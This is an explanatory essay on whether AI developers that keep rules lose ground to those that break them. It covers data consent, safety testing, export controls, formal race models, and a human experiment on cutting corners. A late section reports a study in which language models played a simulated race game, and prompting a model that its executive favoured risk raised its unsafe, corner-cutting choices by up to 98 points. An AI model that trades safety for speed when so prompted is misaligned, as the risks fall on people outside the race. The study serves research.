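# When AI developers that follow the rules lose ground to those that do not

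## What does it mean for restraint to carry a penalty?

AI developers work under a mixture of laws, industry customs and their own promises. These rules determine, for example, which data a company may collect, how long it tests a model before release and which customers it may serve. Following them usually requires restraint, which means forgoing a gain in speed, data, sales or capability to keep a rule, a promise or a safety standard. Restraint carries a penalty when rivals that take the gain end up ahead because of it. Economists have studied the same problem in older industries, in cases such as child labour and bribery. In AI, the worry is that the developers that cared least about the rules will end up with the strongest systems.

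Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have the same engineers, chips and money, and differ only in that Alder follows a particular rule and Birch breaks it. Alder is the rule-follower and Birch the rule-breaker, but only for that rule, since a real company can easily be scrupulous about chip sales and careless about copyright.

Suppose the rule concerns consent to the use of data. Many websites have a robots.txt file, a short text listing which crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) should stay out. Alder skips every site that refuses AI crawlers, while Birch copies those sites anyway. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project that behaved like Alder while building an open Swiss language model. The project went back through web text that others had already gathered and removed pages from sites that had opted out of popular AI crawlers. The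 penalty is the lost text and the labour of filtering.

The penalty for safety testing is mostly delay. Alder holds a finished model back for three months of further tests while Birch signs up customers. Much of the benefit of those tests goes to people who will never pay Alder anything, because harms from AI often fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists this as a market failure, since companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. On competition, it concludes only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" be at a disadvantage to firms that put speed first.

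Export controls are laws that restrict which foreign buyers may receive certain goods, here mainly the advanced chips used to train AI models. If Alder turns away a buyer whose owners it cannot trace, Birch ships the order. Developers also choose to refuse some customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies more than 50% owned by firms based in places such as China from using its models, wherever those companies operate. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The company gave no breakdown of this figure, which appeared in a letter defending its record on national security.

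When Alder refuses a sale, it loses the business and Birch can pick up the customer. Skipping a website only holds Alder back, because Birch could have copied the pages whether or not Alder did.

The compliance gap is the measured difference in performance, speed or revenue between keeping a rule and breaking it, other things equal. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured this gap for training data. They trained two small language models in the same way, one on a body of web text and the other on the same text without the sites that had opted out, which made up 8% of it. Across ten general-knowledge tests, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5 and the filtered one 42.8, so following the rule did not lower average performance on those tests, though gaps did appear in specialised fields such as medicine. Nobody can run such a controlled experiment on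 safety testing or refused sales, so researchers have to compare whole companies, which differ in many other ways.

### Losing the market, or lowering the standard

A compliance gap can change the field by leading compliant developers to copy their rivals or by driving them out of business. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) uses child labour to describe both outcomes. Children are cheaper to hire than adults, so a firm that hires them can cut its prices. Its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business.

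A company that refuses to hire children while its rivals do may go out of business, or it may start hiring children too. The first outcome is selection. Among AI developers, this means that careful ones shrink, leave or never enter while others grow, which changes who holds the market or the lead. The second is adaptation, in which a developer relaxes its own standards because its rivals do not share them. The distinction comes from sociology. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed that competition and selection among organisations might explain what scholars had attributed to adaptation. They reasoned that organisations find it hard to change their structure, so populations may change mainly when new organisations replace old ones.

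The two processes produce different evidence. Selection shows up in market shares, entries and exits, and a review of the field, *Organizational Ecology* (1990), recommends studying the rates at which organisations are founded and die out. This is hard in AI because too few companies work at the frontier to give reliable rates, and a careful developer that never found investors leaves no record. A loss of market share also counts as selection against restraint only if restraint caused it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but this would not count if Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is right to attribute it largely to a period of weaker model quality relative to rivals.

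Adaptation shows up in rewritten policies, especially when the company cites its rivals as the reason. In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, reports that version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with published goals in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors pressing ahead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Market shares alone would not show this, because they could stay the same while every company became less careful.

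How strong should the pull be? Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something that owners buy more of when they are rich. A rival's cheaper methods push down prices, the owner's income falls, and with it the willingness to pay for scruples. It follows that firms with profits to spare can hold out longer. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute that competition as such has this effect. In a simple version of their model, a supplier chooses a price *p* and a level of ethical conduct *a*. Conduct costs the supplier *c(a)* per unit and costs the buyer *φ(a)*, and the supplier values the good done at *αW(a)* per unit. Buyers respond to the net price *q* = *p* + *φ(a)*, so the supplier maximises

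[*q* − *φ(a)* − *c(a)* + *αW(a)*] × *D(q)*,

where *D* is demand. Whatever the shape of *D*, the best *a* is the one that makes *αW(a)* − *φ(a)* − *c(a)* largest, and the intensity of competition has dropped out. Tougher rivals mean that scruples lose more customers, but they also thin the margins, so each lost customer matters less.

The result depends on flexible prices and a cost of good conduct that grows in proportion to output. Neither condition fits AI especially well. A free chatbot has no price to cut, and a safety test costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Dewatripont and Tirole also find an exception that is directly relevant to Alder. Under intense competition, a very ethical supplier may lose money if it acts as it prefers, and it then ends up imitating its less ethical rivals.

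### What kind of rule, and whom it binds

How Birch escapes the cost depends on the rule, and the word "rule" covers at least four situations.

Some norms have no legal force, such as the safety commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in July 2023. A company that quietly dropped one of them would have faced embarrassment but no fine. Under such norms, even a customer can penalize a company for restraint. In February 2026 the US Department of War insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the department designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal district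 court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

A law may be weakly enforced. Chip smuggling is illegal in the United States, and a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) lists seventeen defendants in six investigations, accused of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Those numbers show that prosecutors are active, but not what share of smugglers got away, which is what Birch would want to know.

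A law may bind only some competitors. American export law applies to American goods and technology, so a seller whose chips fall outside the law needs no American licence and can serve the customers that Alder must refuse. More inspectors would deter smugglers but would not stop this seller, because it is breaking no law.

A law may also bind only newcomers, by exempting products, data or firms already in place when it took effect. Birch then avoids the law because it moved early, which puts Alder at a disadvantage for having waited.

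Restraint is still a burden under a common rule, meaning one that binds every relevant developer at once, but it no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals, provided that someone enforces the rule. Companies draw this distinction themselves. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 as saying that the company will admit embedded evaluators (outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access) on its own, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

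Sellers are legally required to obey export controls, so obeying them hardly counts as a sacrifice. But sellers choose how far to go beyond the legal minimum, or how hard to look for evasion by their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the US agency that runs the controls, shows roughly where the legal minimum lay in May 2025. A seller may not go ahead with a deal when it has "knowledge" of a violation, and it may not "self-blind" (avoid finding out). The agency recommends but does not require that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated and who ultimately owns it, and that they ask the data centre for a written statement that it has the power and cooling to run the chips. It describes visiting the site or sending independent auditors as best practice.

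So Alder and Birch could both be within the law, with Birch filing the signed statement and Alder paying someone to go and look. Timing can also matter a great deal, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation in the United States. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked the chipmaker Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The two departments did not say what Nvidia had known before then. The legal minimum also changes. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

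### When breaking a rule pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, reasons that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Applied to a company, this gives the deterrence condition. Breaking a rule does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain.

Suppose Birch would gain 100 by breaking a rule and has a 10 percent chance of being caught. If the penalty is 500, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 500 = 50, and Birch gains 50 on average. If the penalty is 2,000, the expected penalty is 200, and Birch loses 100 on average. Birch breaks even if the penalty is 1,000, or if the penalty stays at 500 and the chance of being caught rises to 20 percent.

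The formula somewhat overstates how much large penalties deter. A start-up with assets of 300 cannot pay 2,000, so its expected loss is at most 30. Becker also notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction deters more than a change in the punishment, but in the formula, doubling either one has the same effect. *G* also depends on what rivals do. If Birch's rivals are all breaking the rule, Birch's gain from joining them includes the customers it would otherwise have lost. Formal models of races are meant to capture this interdependence.

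If a norm has no legal force, the penalty *F* is the damage to the violator's reputation. A larger fine has no effect on a seller outside the law's reach, because there is no offence to detect.

### Rule-breaking and recklessness

Whether the rule deserves to be followed is a separate question. A developer is reckless if it exposes other people to serious harm without due care. Breaking a rule is often reckless, but not always, because some rules are contested and others are badly made.

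The robots.txt file is a good example. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes site owners who write the file from those who copy one, switch on a setting, or choose a web platform that supplies it. The study cites an earlier estimate that publishing software and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files. A crawler that ignores one may be overriding a publisher's deliberate refusal or a default that the owner never noticed. The law was also unclear in 2025, when Fan and colleagues called it an open question whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

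Governments also change their minds about rules. The United States withdrew its AI Diffusion Rule, a broad licensing scheme for exports of advanced chips and models. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes the replacement controls as more tailored. A seller that thought the original scheme excessive was not obviously careless. Shleifer goes further and argues that some conduct is considered ethical only because it serves a narrow interest. His example is trade unions' appeals to "Buy American".

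Following a rule does not prove that a company is careful. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). The committee also said that the Commerce Department had approved those sales. If the sales were a mistake, stricter compliance by Nvidia would not have prevented them.

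## Under what conditions do models predict that the less careful developer wins?

Suppose that Alder, the rule-follower, holds 80 percent of a market and grows by 20 percent a year. Birch holds the other 20 percent and grows faster because it breaks the rule. Birch has to make up a fourfold difference in size, which takes

*t* = ln 4 ÷ ln[(1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + *a*)]

years, where *a* and *b* are the yearly growth rates of Alder and Birch. If Birch grows by 30 percent a year, it catches Alder in about 17 years. If it doubles every year, it needs less than three. And if breaking the rule adds only one percentage point, so that Birch grows by 21 percent, it needs 167 years. A compliance gap can therefore be real and still too small to change who leads within any period that matters to a company.

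The example treats both growth rates as fixed. In practice, Alder might notice Birch gaining on it and lower its own standards, or Birch might cause an accident that ruins one or both of them. One company might also reach a prize that settles the contest long before the 17 years are up. Several formal models include these possibilities, and they predict different winners.

### A race that makes its winner careless

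*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

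Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival succeed. Against that, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event its AI is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with *μ* = 1 each choose a safety level of one half, so half of such races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80 percent. If *μ* is 2, two teams take every precaution, because skill now counts for so much that cutting corners adds little to the score.

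If the two teams learn their own capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger chances. The risk is also two thirds if each team knows the other's capabilities as well, because a leader with a close rival has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

The less careful team does not win this race, however. When teams know only their own capabilities, the more capable ones choose more safety and still come first. The winner is therefore the most careful entrant, although rivalry makes it less careful than it would like to be. Competition changes how teams behave without selecting for the less careful ones. The model could hardly produce such selection, because all the teams have the same values and none values following a rule for its own sake.

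### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled three types of developer in *To regulate or not*. One always follows safety precautions, one never does, and a conditional type starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. They race in pairs over a set number of rounds, and an unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one.

In each round, the two developers share some market income in proportion to their speed, and safe developers pay for their precautions out of their share. The first to finish takes a large prize, which they split if they tie. In any round, an unsafe developer may be caught and lose that round's income. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability *p* if it cuts corners in every round.

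The table below shows average payoffs per round, calculated from the paper's formulas with a market income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a prize of 10,000. Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, with a 10 percent chance of being found out in each round and a 60 percent chance of a setback.

| Own conduct | Rival's conduct | Race of 100 rounds | Race of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
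| Safe | Safe | 51 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 61 | 0.87 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 31 | 0.80 |

In the short race, cutting corners gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, even though two safe developers would each get 51 and two unsafe ones would each get 31. In the long race, safety gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, because the prize is spread over a million rounds and is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round. Speed therefore gains almost nothing, while the chance of losing everything is still 60 percent. An article about the model in The Conversation calls the short races "AI sprints", which the corner-cutters always won in simulations of the model.

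For short races Han and colleagues derive two thresholds, which follow from the prize alone. Two safe developers split it. Two unsafe developers also split it, *s* times as quickly, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety spreads through the population only under a stricter condition. Add up what each type wins against one safe and one unsafe opponent. The safe developer gets half a prize from the first and nothing from the second. The unsafe one gets a whole prize and then a half, three times as much in all, so safety prevails only when

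*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but careless developers still take over. The conditional type does not help in a short race, because it falls behind in the first round and never wins the prize. Adding competitors widens the zone, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that cuts corners.

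Below 33 percent, the less careful developers win, and the paper counts this as the better outcome and warns that regulation would do harm. That conclusion deserves some suspicion because the welfare measure averages only the developers' own payoffs. Even in the version where setbacks spread, they spread only among participants in the race, so the measure leaves out any harm to outsiders.

Here too, a type of conduct "wins" when it becomes common because developers imitate whoever is doing well. This is again adaptation as Han and colleagues interpret it, although the same arithmetic could describe careless firms replacing careful ones. Which kind of race AI developers are in depends on what they expect to earn before it ends. A company is in a long race if it lives on its current customers, and in a short one if it believes a single breakthrough will decide the outcome.

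### What happens when one developer slows alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models what a developer gains and loses by slowing down. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

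Speed creates danger because safety knowledge takes time to build up. A slower developer knows more about how to control its models when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer exposed to the risks of that level. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three developers.

They also compete for a commercial prize, such as market leadership, and an earlier arrival improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent, against one third if all three arrive together. Each developer's payoff is

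(chance that no catastrophe occurs) × (discount for waiting) × (*Πp* + *B*),

where *Π* is the prize, *p* the chance of winning it and *B* what the developer is worth without it. Gan sets *Π* at three times *B*.

One more month of delay lowers the total hazard, but developers accept it only if the reduction is large enough. Under a common rule, all three developers wait together and one of them still gets the prize, so the month costs only the interest on future profits. Gan puts that interest, and therefore the required reduction, at 0.25 percent. A developer deciding for itself counts only the third of the reduction that protects its own stake, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 percent. It would also lose ground in the contest by waiting, which adds 7.5 percentage points. It therefore refuses the delay unless the month cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the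 reduction required under a common rule.

When all three race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent.

These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and adjusted how strongly the prize attracts them until they did so in the model. The model then calculates that the best common rule allows research just 0.06 percent of computing power, which is close to a halt. If the rule may delay takeoff by no more than a year, the risk falls only to 47 percent. Gan also tried a milder scenario with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule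 then lowers that chance to 4 percent, and a racing developer's bar for accepting a delay is about 7 times as high as the common one, rather than 33 times.

The results for a single developer that holds back are these:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share its rivals then choose | Catastrophe probability if it slows alone | Catastrophe probability if all adopt its share |
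|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Slowing alone achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring at the same research share. A fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent is still large, but the developer that slows ends up worse off. By Gan's formulas, a developer that cuts research to 0.06 percent arrives after 69 months and its rivals after about 20. Its chance of the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles, because the rivals get a safer world and a nearly even chance at the prize.

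When Alder drops back, its rivals slow down partway, from 50 to 35 percent. Each already has much better odds than before, so extra speed adds proportionally less to what it can expect to gain. But rivals don't always respond this way. When one of *N* equal developers slows down slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B* and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers, that boundary is 3 times *B*, which is also the value in Gan's baseline, so a slight slowdown by one developer there has no effect on the others.

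Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race, because each developer can still set its own pace and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still lower risk by increasing safety work. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though developers would respond by racing harder. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 percent. Gan does not model the auditing itself, so the conclusion applies only to speed, and the model does not estimate how many dangerous systems a good auditor would catch.

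### When two rivals can both hold back

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and keeps it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change pace at any moment and respond to each other, which makes mutual restraint possible without any rule.

Each firm can move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either exceeds it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

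"Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because it forgoes some of its own progress but is spared some of its rival's. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, namely (1 − *g*)*α*. What happens depends on how these two costs compare with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh condense into a single rate called the effective hazard:

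- If the hazard is below the first cost, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing. Either one would do better by racing.
- If it lies between the two costs, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above the second cost, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, since a firm would gain by holding back for a while even against a rival that never does.

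In one example, the two costs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the hazard is 0.9, so both firms would prefer that both pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares only about profit will not accept it. The leader would earn more by slowing down if the rival were going to stop when it caught up.

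Even when pacing holds, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. A careful leader therefore loses its lead but is not overtaken, a milder outcome than the one Gan calculates. Fudenberg and Koh also show that pacing is easier to sustain when progress on safety is faster, the danger is greater, or firms are more patient.

A pact to pace development is harder to sustain when rivals can see a firm's progress only once it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that breaks the pact can race unseen during that lag and keep its lead, even if its rival responds as soon as it finds out. When the hazard is high enough to make pacing worthwhile but too low to deter a secret sprint, the pact survives only if the lag is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on systems that a company has not yet released.

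This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information raises the risk, because the two models treat timing differently. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact continuously, so they can use what they learn to respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of companies that release new AI models several times a year, although it assumes that a firm can interpret its rival's progress.

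### More rivals, and customers who pay for safety

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of firms matters when each must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.) In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

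Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects to be worse off if AGI arrives than if it doesn't. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This is one explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why some ask for rules that would bind them too.

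Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can leave each with enough for safety as well as speed. This suggests that a cap on computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry. The article also finds that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. Gan's answer is less hopeful, because whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize.

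None of these models contains a customer who prefers the safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes such customers, but it covers everyday accidents, not catastrophes. A single provider sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The provider and the businesses can both pay for additional safety training to reduce such accidents, and they bargain over the provider's fee.

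Competition now favours safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profits. The developers in Gan's model also overspend to take business from one another, but they overspend on speed. However, competition also reduces the agencies' profits, and each agency spends less on safety as the number of agencies grows.

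The provider has weaker reasons to be careful. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that value in the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. In the model, a legal minimum never lowers total safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether a careful provider would lose to a careless one. It does suggest that the market would reward some kinds of care more than others. Alder could charge travel agencies for a chatbot that embarrasses them less often, but probably not for a lower risk to people who never deal with the agency.

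### Where the models agree and where they differ

In all the race models, carelessness is an advantage when it actually speeds up development and being first is worth a great deal compared with the income earned along the way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take every precaution once skill matters enough. In Gan's model, halving the importance of arriving early cuts racing developers' share of research from 50 to 8 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

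The outcome also depends on who bears the harm. In a short race, unsafe developers hold back only if their own ruin is likely enough. Developers in Gan's model race partly because two thirds of the hazard they create falls on what their rivals have at stake. Businesses in Tsoy's model invest in safety because they bear the harm from their own accidents.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the share that developers devote to research rises from 11 percent with two developers to 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the maximum, with four. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, additional teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

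The models differ most in how rivals respond when one developer holds back. In Han and colleagues' model, developers that cut corners never respond, and they win if the race is short. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if the commitment is credible, while in Gan's model rivals slow down partway and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the response can depend on expectations alone, so the same two firms might race or pace themselves under identical conditions. Further mathematics can't establish which expectation real companies hold, but a laboratory experiment can show how people behave in such a race, and the record of actual developers offers some evidence too.

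## Do people and firms cut corners when rivals do?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a version of Han's earlier race model into a game that people played online for money. Each participant ran a company racing against one other participant's. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

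Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

Only players who won or tied could be penalized for playing Unsafe. They could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

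### Two failed predictions and some patterns

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected choices among gambles in a preliminary task to predict how often people played Unsafe. Instead, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at either level of risk, and their choices among the gambles made no detectable difference. The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

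The rules of the game may partly explain why the results for 60 and 90 percent looked so similar. This table, calculated from the payoffs above, shows what a player could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length of a race, against a rival who always played Safe.

| Unsafe moves out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
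| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A player could take the whole prize with a single Unsafe move if the rival made none, and with only one such move the maximum risk hardly mattered. Once both players were cutting corners, each had to play Unsafe more often to stay ahead. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

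After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, controlling for the player's own last move and position. Players whose first move was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

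The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, has weaker support. It appears only in regressions that let the effect of position vary with the previous round's moves, and then mainly after rounds in which both players had been Safe. After those rounds, it is statistically significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). But in the estimates for players who had just played Unsafe, they were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again if they were ahead.

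Winners played Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules of the game guarantee this. Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds and only Unsafe moves are faster, so whoever plays Unsafe more often finishes ahead. Because this speed advantage is built into the rules, the results can't show whether carelessness brings speed in practice.

Anyone who searches a dataset for patterns will find some by luck, so a *p*-value just under 0.05 is weaker evidence for the other patterns than it would be for a prediction made in advance. The copying result (*p* = 0.002) would remain significant after a standard correction for about twenty comparisons, but the result about falling behind would not after a correction for two. However, the estimated effect of a rival's Unsafe move is less than half as large, and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057), in the type of regression the researchers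 had originally planned, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were careless throughout.

A stronger test would have a computer play the rival on a fixed schedule, so that the player's earlier moves could not influence the rival's. It would also include a version without a rival. Everyone in this experiment had one, so the results cannot show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. If people do copy each other, this would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which expectations about a rival can determine whether a firm races.

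### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. The first five rounds of each race gave these Unsafe shares:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
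| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but most of the difference between models and people doesn't show up in the averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two, both of which began with a Safe move by each side.

The AI models also differed in what they responded to. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely predicted what GPT-5-nano did. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. An evolutionary model of the game predicts Unsafe shares of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels, from lowest to highest. Claude Opus 5 came closer to that prediction than people did, whose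 shares were 64, 56 and 56 percent.

Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, had made no difference.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven models in the comparison. Their study is a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for human executives. It provides little evidence about how an AI company would behave, since rewording the prompt can make a cautious model reckless.

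### Garages that pass dirty cars

In the experiment, cutting corners could hurt only the player who did it. Vehicle-emissions testing is closer to what worries people about AI, because the harm falls on everyone who breathes the exhaust. New York State leaves the testing to private garages and fixes the price of a test, so a garage cannot compete on price but can still attract drivers by passing their cars.

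*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing these customers matters because garages make most of their profit from repairs. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year.

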